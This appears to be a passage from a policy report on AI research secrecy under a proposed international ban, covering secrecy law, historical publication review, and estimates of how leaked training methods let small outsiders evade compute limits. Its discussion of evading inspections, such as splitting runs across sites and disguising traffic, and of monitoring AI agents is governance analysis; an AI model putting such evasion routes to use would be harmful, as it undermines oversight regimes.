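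The subject of an AI secrecy law would also be hard to define. A faster way to multiply large tables of numbers can speed up weather forecasts as well as AI training. A graduate student or an AI agent running experiments overnight might discover it without suspecting that it was secret. The Atomic Energy Act makes disclosure a crime only if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe the disclosure will. An AI law with the same condition would be fair to the student but would rarely lead to a conviction.

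Even clear violations seldom lead to a trial under the Act. A trial can force the government to reveal more of the secret, so agencies often prefer to discipline a leaker quietly. When prosecutors do bring charges, they usually rely on the Espionage Act. In 2008 they brought espionage charges against Ben-Ami Kadish, an American who had passed documents to an Israeli agent, although the documents included Restricted Data.

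Still, a law can slow research without catching everyone who breaks it. Scher and colleagues would start by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Gross found that companies left fields in which they could no longer sell or patent their inventions, which supports this approach. Researchers who could not publish a discovery, sell it or mention it to an employer would have similar reasons to work on something else. The law would therefore lower the rate of rediscovery in the earlier formula for the life of a secret. It would have much less effect on a foreign government or on people who think the ban is wrong.

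A born-secret rule also works faster than a list, because it covers a new discovery immediately, before any official has heard of it. An American agency that wants to add a method to a list may need up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another review of up to 90 days. These steps can take as long as eight months, not counting the time to draft the change, while the best Chinese models have on average trailed American ones by only seven months. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps.

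### What free-speech law would allow

American courts treat an order not to publish as a "prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional. Whether they would do so for AI methods depends partly on whether software counts as speech. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish encryption software, which it classed as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued for the right to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court did not extend this reasoning to the machine-readable form of a program. The government loosened its rules, and the decision never became binding.

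Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read. Algorithms are already the hardest part of AI to contain, and the law would then protect them the most. They think a court might protect a company's algorithms less than a university's, but a ban would have to cover both.

To block a paper's publication, the government would probably have to show the direct, immediate and irreparable harm that Stewart required. Test explosions and two destroyed cities had shown what nuclear weapons do, but Mark and Scher note that the government has no comparable demonstration for AI. The harm from a paper that made training 30% cheaper would also be indirect, because someone would still have to build a dangerous model and misuse it or lose control of it. A complete recipe for a dangerous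 agent, which anyone with ordinary computers could follow, would be closer to the hydrogen bomb article.

Courts accept weaker evidence for some other restrictions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The government did not have to prove that an attack was coming. Mark and Scher think similar reasoning could support limits on releasing models that help people make biological weapons. They also expect courts to accept a licensing system for models if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government must justify each refusal.

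An international agreement would not remove these limits, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Article VIII's ban on teaching and publishing would therefore face the same test as an ordinary American law. Its ban on research would be easier to defend, since running an experiment on a thousand chips is more conduct than speech. The research ban would stop work that needs many chips, but it would not stop people from developing good ideas without them.

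The government has much more control over people who agree to secrecy than over independent researchers who make the same discoveries without having promised anything. A licensed laboratory could require every employee to promise, before seeing any research, to submit future writing for approval. Courts have enforced such promises against former intelligence officers, even when their books contained no secrets.

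## Publication review and voluntary silence

A promise to submit writing for approval binds only the people who made it. Since 1939, scientists and officials have several times asked researchers who had made no such promise to withhold results. The best-known requests concerned nuclear fission, cryptography and bird flu.

### Fission, 1939 to 1941

Leo Szilard saw a need for nuclear secrecy years before other physicists did. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent.

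After news of fission spread in January 1939, the next question was how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, because a chain reaction needs those neutrons to split further nuclei. The only groups trying to find out were Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris and one at Columbia University in New York that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi. When Szilard suggested secrecy to Fermi, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Joliot-Curie that bombs might be possible, and said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing.

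The French did not reply. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi had written to them about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, they assumed the Americans had dropped the idea of withholding results, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

In March 1939, physicists had not yet published how many neutrons each fission released. The Columbia physicists estimated about two, barely enough for a chain reaction. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication, and on 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a proposal to Paris. Under this plan, physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first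 but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was possible and thought nobody could keep important results from military experts, but he went along. Ord adds that Bohr objected on principle, because he believed the world's progress depended on science staying open and above national disputes. Later in the war, Bohr proposed making the Soviet Union a partner in the bomb project to prevent an arms race. Churchill blocked the idea, although Soviet spies were already getting the secrets.

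In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that he preferred to publish. He disliked secrecy, and he thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb and would be easier to fund if his team published first. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart suggests he might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. The French also believed the secret was already out, because an American news service had reported neutrons from uranium in February. But that report concerned the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by themselves.

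Columbia then gave up and published too. The French estimate, three to four neutrons per fission, appeared on 22 April. It was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists, and some in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission. The pact would not have covered Germany, where chemists had discovered fission, or the Soviet Union. Full compliance might still have gained several months, because the measurement took skill and a strong radioactive source, and no third group was attempting it.

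Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactor design, then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. Later that year, the German physicists mismeasured graphite. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

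Weart thinks that publishing the graphite result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate value in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to miss, though. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a case study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German program, but that the delay may have mattered little because the program was far behind for other reasons.

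In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium without realizing it had anything to do with bombs. Louis Turner of Princeton had just agreed, at Szilard's request, to hold back a paper on the next step, plutonium. After protests about the neptunium paper from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors asking them to send him every paper on fission. A committee of physicists would read each paper by mail, release it if it was harmless, and otherwise show it only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised authors that their withheld papers would eventually be published with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit.

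Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. Soviet physicists drew conclusions from the silence itself, but the papers stayed out of print. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), two of the 18 withheld papers were reports on plutonium submitted in early 1941 and published in April 1946. The discoverers still received credit despite the delay, as Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan won a Nobel Prize in 1951.

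### Cryptography, 1977 to about 1990

The NSA had far less success with academic cryptographers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had discovered earlier. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA regarded the technique as classified, though it acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material.

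In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's work that papers on encryption might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, said Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and told Hellman that the university would defend him, but that he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. That October Hellman presented his students' papers for them, because Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student, and the government took no action.

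The Patent Office also put secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle hoped to sell. It lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests. Inman then sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but the NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that the Justice Department had meanwhile concluded that using the export rules to block private cryptographers' ideas was unconstitutional.

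In 1980 a national association of universities set up a nine-member study group, which included the NSA's lawyer. The group proposed that authors voluntarily send a paper to the NSA for review when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but could ignore the panel's conclusion. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

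Accounts differ on how well this worked. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counts about 46 papers reviewed by 1982. The NSA objected to two, and everyone accepted the solution in both cases. Two years later Pierce reported that cryptographers had "all but officially ignored" the system. Both accounts could be right if a few cooperative institutions supplied most of the papers. MIT, for example, was already sending the NSA all its cryptography results.

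By 1989 the NSA said it approved about 93% of the papers it received, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989). That year Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, though the agency said it had no record of reviewing the paper. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the restriction, and Gilmore legally sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network.

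Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Banks and companies needed encryption, and many researchers thought that publishing it made people safer. Foreign governments also adopted the new methods more slowly than Inman had feared, which limited the harm to American eavesdropping. He now says he would have asked how soon the academics could supply encryption good enough to protect companies as well as the government.

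### Bird flu, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic.

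Fouchier described the work at a conference in September. The researchers had already submitted the two papers to *Science* and *Nature* when the government's biosecurity advisory board examined them that autumn. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments, the first time it had asked for such cuts. The journals wanted a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, but officials could not devise one that was both lawful and practical.

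In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted about a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its decision, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Some members were persuaded that the revised papers posed less risk than they had thought and would help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Both papers came out in full that spring and summer.

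American policy has since moved the review to an earlier stage. From March 2012, agencies had to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses, and then required a special review before funding them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter rules, but Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September without a new policy.

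The U.S. government released its policy on high-risk life sciences research on 28 July 2026. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen more harmful properties, and requires independent assessments of other risky projects. The law firm Butler Snow explains in *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* that the policy replaces a system based mainly on lists with a broader judgment of risk.

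The Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives the fullest description of the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. Researchers must weigh a project's risks and benefits before they apply for money, and an independent board takes over reviews that funding agencies used to do. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Extending the rules to privately funded research would take an act of Congress. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, and those suspensions remain in force. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

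### Why most of these attempts failed

| Attempt | Who could do the work | When reviewers saw it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups for the key measurement | After the experiment | One refusal ended the pact |
| Fission, 1940–1941 | A small number of American laboratories | After the experiment, through the journals | Sensitive papers stayed unpublished until 1946 |
| Cryptography, 1980s | A few dozen researchers at first, then many more | When the author submitted the paper | Few changes; the system faded |
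| H5N1, 2011–2012 | A few specialized laboratories | After a conference talk and submission | Full publication |

A voluntary pact needs every group to cooperate. If each of n groups has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 0.95<sup>n</sup>. That is 90% for two groups, 36% for 20 and less than 1% for 100. In practice groups watch one another, which makes a pact more fragile. Joliot-Curie refused to join partly because he expected others to publish, and the Columbia group published because he had refused.

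Breit's committee avoided this problem by working through editors. A physicist who rejected its decision would have struggled to find an American journal that would print the paper. Researchers can now post their papers online themselves, and even in 1989 Gilmore needed only a computer network. It also helped Breit that most American physicists feared Hitler, whereas the cryptographers disagreed with the NSA about whether publication was harmful at all. Pierce mentions two other American schemes that fit this pattern. Newspapers generally followed a narrow censorship code during the Second World War, but a vague plan in the 1950s to stop businesses from sending unclassified information abroad largely failed.

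In each case, reviewers first saw the work when the researchers already had a result and wanted credit for it. If reviewers assess a project before the experiment, researchers lose less from a refusal and there is no discovery to keep secret, but the reviewers have to predict what the work will produce. In the 1970s, the NSA checked grant applications in cryptography and approved one from Ronald Rivest because its wording was too general to reveal a threat. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, the public version of the encryption method that Clifford Cocks had found at GCHQ.

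Wallerstein warned against copying the cryptography review in other fields. Cryptographers then published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of them troublesome, and the NSA had the expertise to judge them. AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, and no government agency knows the subject as well as the leading companies do.

### From GPT-2 to trade secrets

OpenAI experimented with voluntary restraint in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. It published a paper on the method but at first released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no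 strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but outsiders could use the published method to rebuild the model in six months without OpenAI's weights.

By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding the method as well. Its report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing both competition and safety. That year Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress.

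In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and said that authors had to convince several reviewers. One of these staff members doubted that the company would release Google's 2017 transformer paper today. Staff also said the company had held back a paper that showed its Gemini model in a bad light, and another on a weakness in ChatGPT. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year. In October 2025 *The Information* reported that Meta had also begun requiring an extra review of papers from its main AI research laboratory, which had been known for openness.

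In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published important mathematical results but still kept the design and training of their best models secret. Publication reviews show that a company can delay its own papers, but not that its managers would judge danger well, because they can use the same review to suppress an embarrassing safety finding. Withholding results also works only until a rival publishes similar ones, as DeepSeek did four months after OpenAI released o1.

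### Review inside a licensed laboratory

A licensed laboratory under a ban would have fewer rivals who could publish the same result, and it could make review a condition of employment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking compliance with limits on AI research. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring organizations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from appearing or spreading. Three of the 28 bear directly on publication.

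The first is registration of research plans, in which researchers would describe a project to the authorities before starting it. Software could do most of the sorting. Scher expects this mainly to prevent people from doing forbidden research by accident. It also removes an excuse, because anyone who then does forbidden work has either received a wrong decision from the authorities or bypassed them. Registration has the same difficulty the NSA had with Rivest's application.

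Under prepublication review, the authorities would check results before release. Scher proposes that they look for evidence that the work itself was forbidden. At a licensed laboratory, where the work is legal, they would instead have to judge what an outsider could do with the paper.

Limiting the spread of algorithms and data would mean keeping today's unpublished methods secret. A covert project would then have to start from public knowledge, perhaps several months behind the leading companies. Scher thinks this would only delay such a project. It could still make its own progress, and methods are often small enough to leak.

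A laboratory could combine the three. A team would register its question, its planned experiments and the most dangerous result it could imagine, and reviewers would decide who could see the work. The team would have to stop and report if it found something much more powerful than expected, because Rivest's case shows that the original plan may not indicate what the work will produce. Before release, a second group of reviewers would read the paper along with any code, slides and talks. They would make cuts before anyone outside the laboratory saw a version, to avoid the mistake made with the Smyth Report. The laboratory could borrow Breit's promise of a dated record and later publication, which would matter most to young researchers. It could also borrow the cryptographers' right of appeal, though here the panel's decision would bind the author.

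Even careful reviewers would make mistakes. Suppose the laboratory writes 200 papers a year, of which 10 would help an outsider build a dangerous agent. Reviewers who catch 90% of the dangerous papers and wrongly block 10% of the rest would release one dangerous paper and hold back 19 harmless ones each year. A second, fully independent review of the papers that passed would reduce the dangerous releases to about one every ten years but block another 17 harmless papers a year. Real reviewers would probably overlook some of the same dangers, so the second review would help less than this.

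AI agents could run an experiment overnight, before any committee had met. The laboratory could give agents chips only for tasks in a registered plan, and use other AI systems to read their code and logs. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But the AI reviewer would have to be competent and hard to trick, and inspectors would need proof that it had checked everything.

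Governments already know how to run some of the measures in the catalog. They station inspectors in nuclear power plants, interview scientists, and pay whistleblowers. Hospitals review experiments on patients in advance, and the American government reviews patent applications for secrets. Nobody has used registration or prepublication review to enforce a ban on AI research, so there is no record of how often reviewers misjudge training methods. Using AI to check code for violations is also untested, although companies use similar tools to find bugs. Measures that check what chips are doing are the least developed. Scher thinks several of them still need considerable research, and all of them would miss a data center that inspectors had not found.

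## What a leaked training method lets an outsider build

A training method could get past a licensed laboratory's reviewers and reach someone with a few uninspected chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen methods could save a rival years of work. The outsider's gain depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

How capable a model an outsider can train depends on how much compute they have and how efficiently their training method uses it. A ban caps compute by limiting chips and training runs. A leaked method raises efficiency, and inspectors can't confiscate it. With a method ten times as efficient, the outsider can train with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a model that would take others 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

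### A worked example with 16 chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Developers don't have to report runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Anyone with chips that have more combined computing power than 16 H100s must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but a small company could.

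An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, 16 of them do 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so the time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take the outsider two years, which Scher and colleagues consider slow enough to make a secret run impractical. With a leaked method that is ten times as efficient, the outsider gets the same result from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which takes 73 days. If the outsider obtained every improvement from three years in which efficiency tripled each year, the combined gain would be 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 times, and the run would take 27 days.

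These figures assume the chips run day and night and that the first attempt succeeds. If experiments and failed runs use half the chips' time, every figure doubles. The figures also assume the method delivers its full gain at this scale, and that gains on standard tests carry over to the abilities that make an agent dangerous.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted the next word in standard texts. They started from a known relationship between a model's prediction error and its size:

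error = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Better methods enter the formula as a fixed yearly percentage growth in the effective values of N and D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates together give the yearly saving in compute.

By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to yearly efficiency gains of between 1.8-fold and more than sixfold. In the same analysis, the estimated gain from the transformer was 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

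The trend implies a 22,000-fold saving when compounded from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues never observed one that large. They warn that their results don't show that applying every modern method can make a very small model match a large one.

### Newer estimates

Ho has since raised the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is a tenfold gain each year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also accepts a serious criticism of the 2024 study, that it treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Correcting this could make the measured rate up to nine times slower.

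MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each level of ability, it tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least training compute. The compute required fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels. This is the relevant rate for an outsider who is catching up, because it measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

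But part of that gain comes from distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger model's answers. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. An outsider can reduce compute this way only with access to a suitable larger model.

Other recent estimates are lower. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.55-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment rather than comparing published models. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and found that recipes and text together gave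 a gain of 1.57-fold a year.

The table applies each rate for three years to the two-year run on 16 H100s.

| Source | Gain per year | Time to match a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 189 days |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.55-fold | 44 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 27 days |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 18 hours |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 4 hours |
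| MIRI, higher figure | 60-fold | 5 minutes |

The bottom rows are not reliable forecasts, because MIRI's rates may not last. The rates come from about two years in which developers spent heavily on data and learned to train reasoning models. But even the lowest rate reduces two years to about six months.

The estimates also don't show what a thief would need to take. Patel and Han found that over the six years, better data had reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model design only 3.7-fold. Replacing the 2019 recipe and text with those of 2025 reduced it about 15-fold in total, which is less than the product of the two figures. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, had already argued that data matters more. A training collection can contain trillions of words and would be slow to smuggle out of a guarded building, but the recipe for making it may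 be short. The makers of one recent collection trained a small program to predict which web pages would improve a model, and kept those pages. An outsider who learned of a better filter could apply it to the public web.

### How much of the gain a small outsider gets

Some methods save the same share of compute in every run, while others save more in larger runs. To find out which are which, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations. For each comparison they calculated

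gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same result

Most of the changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain, and the gain hardly depended on scale. The transformer was an exception. Its gain over the LSTM, an older word-by-word design, was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend continues, the gain reaches 352-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, though the largest runs used far more. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and the amount of training text also helped larger runs more.

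Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered together produced a 3,360-fold gain at that scale, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012, but less than a 100-fold gain in small runs. They conclude that developers with more compute benefit more from new methods. An outsider with few chips should therefore gain less from a leak than a large developer would.

However, the small runs in this study used only about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in under a second. The same chips would need nine and a half days for 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues expect the full 3,360-fold gain. The outsider in the example therefore has enough compute to benefit from most past innovations. Dependence on scale would protect a ban from leaked methods only if they help mainly above about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain,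 because it extrapolates from experiments of at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to runs more than ten thousand times as large.

Private know-how appears to matter most for smaller models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

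An outsider who stole a company's methods would probably gain less than that. Microsoft had the largest advantage, presumably because of its small Phi models, which learned partly from text written by larger models. Someone who stole the method would still need that text or a model to write it. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within companies. After allowing for compute and release date, models in the top tenth were at least 41 times as efficient as those in the bottom tenth. Some of that gap may reflect specialization, but it suggests that even a company that owns the know-how doesn't always get the same benefit from it.

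A thief also cannot expect the gains from several stolen methods to multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured the improvements since the LSTM one at a time, and the product of the individual gains was 21.7. Using all the improvements together gave a gain of 7.9, because some of them overlapped.

The outsider also needs data, memory and skill. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP trains a model with about 91 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens. Public web collections are large enough. But standard training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which comes to 1.5 terabytes for this model, and 16 H100s have only 1.3. A method ten times as efficient removes this obstacle because it cuts the run to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the model then has about 29 billion weights if the best ratio stays the same.

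Skill is harder to replace. The outsider has to choose dozens of settings, and a leaked description may give values that suit only a much larger model. A big company would find the right ones through many small trial runs, but every trial on the outsider's 16 chips delays the main run. AI agents can supply some of the missing judgment, but the outsider still has to test their suggestions on the same 16 chips.

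### Methods that improve public models

An outsider who starts from a public model avoids most of these problems because someone else has already done the pre-training. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They had released the weights of many of these models, and no government can recall those weights. The draft agreement therefore lets people keep running such models but limits further training of each to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

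OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Suppose a leaked post-training method improves it as much as ten times the compute would have. An outsider could then post-train the model in a few days and get the equivalent of a 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run, which would take 16 H100s a hundred years from scratch with the old methods.

A tenfold gain is plausible. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study that attributed gains of 5-fold to 30-fold to individual post-training methods, and a 2025 estimate of a roughly tenfold gain for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. The s1 distillation experiment needed 16 chips for less than half an hour, and the draft agreement leaves that many chips unmonitored. Sixteen chips would take 73 days to reach the post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the first week of training requires no report.

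Today's public models already include many of these improvements, so only a new method would add much. Post-training also works best at bringing out knowledge a model already has. Memory is another constraint. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s could just about run such a model, but ordinary training would need several times the memory, so the outsider would have to use a smaller model or change only a small part of the weights.

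### The leaks that would most weaken a ban

A new post-training method for public models would probably do the most damage, because the experiments are cheap and no ban can undo the pre-training already done. A leaked method for training one model across many separate sites could be nearly as harmful, because it would increase the compute an outsider can use for training. A group with a hundred sets of 16 H100s, worth about $50 million in total at 2025 prices, could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a week if it lost no time to communication between sites.

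The draft agreement treats chips that work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to notice it. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic, though a competent group might disguise it. Other possible responses are to limit the memory in unmonitored clusters or to lower their maximum size. AI companies continue to publish research on distributed training, so a ban that began today could keep only the unpublished part secret.

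The value of a leaked pre-training method to an outsider depends on whether it works in training runs below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Software for coordinating tens of thousands of chips, like some of what Linwei Ding took from Google, would be nearly useless to someone with 16 chips.

A leaked training method would be more useful to a government with a hidden data center than to an outsider with less computing power. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could do 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days. It would need a little over three years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A leaked method that cut the compute needed tenfold would reduce that to less than four months. A site this large could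 also use methods that depend on scale, so Gundlach's argument applies least to the outsiders with the most resources.

A method for making agents better at AI research could matter beyond its immediate gain, because the agents might then find further methods. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this process would speed up by itself only if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though it has been rising. Their estimate is for companies with plenty of chips for experiments. With 16 chips, an outsider's agents would soon spend most of their time waiting for results.

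### Leaks compared with delay

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so, and lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. Some are reversible, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, but better training methods are almost impossible to reverse. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

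If efficiency triples every year, it rises ninefold during a two-year delay, nearly as much as the tenfold gain from the leak. At Ho's newer rate, one year is enough for a gain of about that size. After a 27-fold gain, a government that wanted the original level of protection would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to 0.6 of an H100, which would mean monitoring individual chips instead of small clusters.

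Delay does more damage than a leak of the same size because it helps everyone who reads the published research. Each year of delay also lets manufacturers sell more chips, some of which end up where governments can't find them, and lets developers release stronger public models. If somebody has already trained a model that is dangerous to run, a ban on training comes too late. Barnett points out that nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, and that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips may run on a few.

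An early limit on compute might also slow the discovery of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers may overlook an innovation that looks unimpressive in small runs. This supports Barnett's case for acting early, but a limit would not stop all progress, since many past innovations needed little hardware to find. Researchers have had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs while companies have kept building larger clusters, but under a ban, outsiders would concentrate on those methods.

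A leak of the laboratory's secrets becomes more dangerous as a ban slows everyone else's progress. Today, a tenfold gain from a leak is worth about two years of progress at Ho's original rate. If a ban slowed outside progress to 10% a year, the same leak would be worth 24 years.

Barnett warns that nobody knows beforehand which improvement in methods, or how many untracked chips, would make restraint impossible, and recommends acting before the evidence is clear. If a method leaks, the draft agreement lets its director-general lower the training limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. This works only if the laboratory learns of the leak.

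## Which findings a licensed safety laboratory could release

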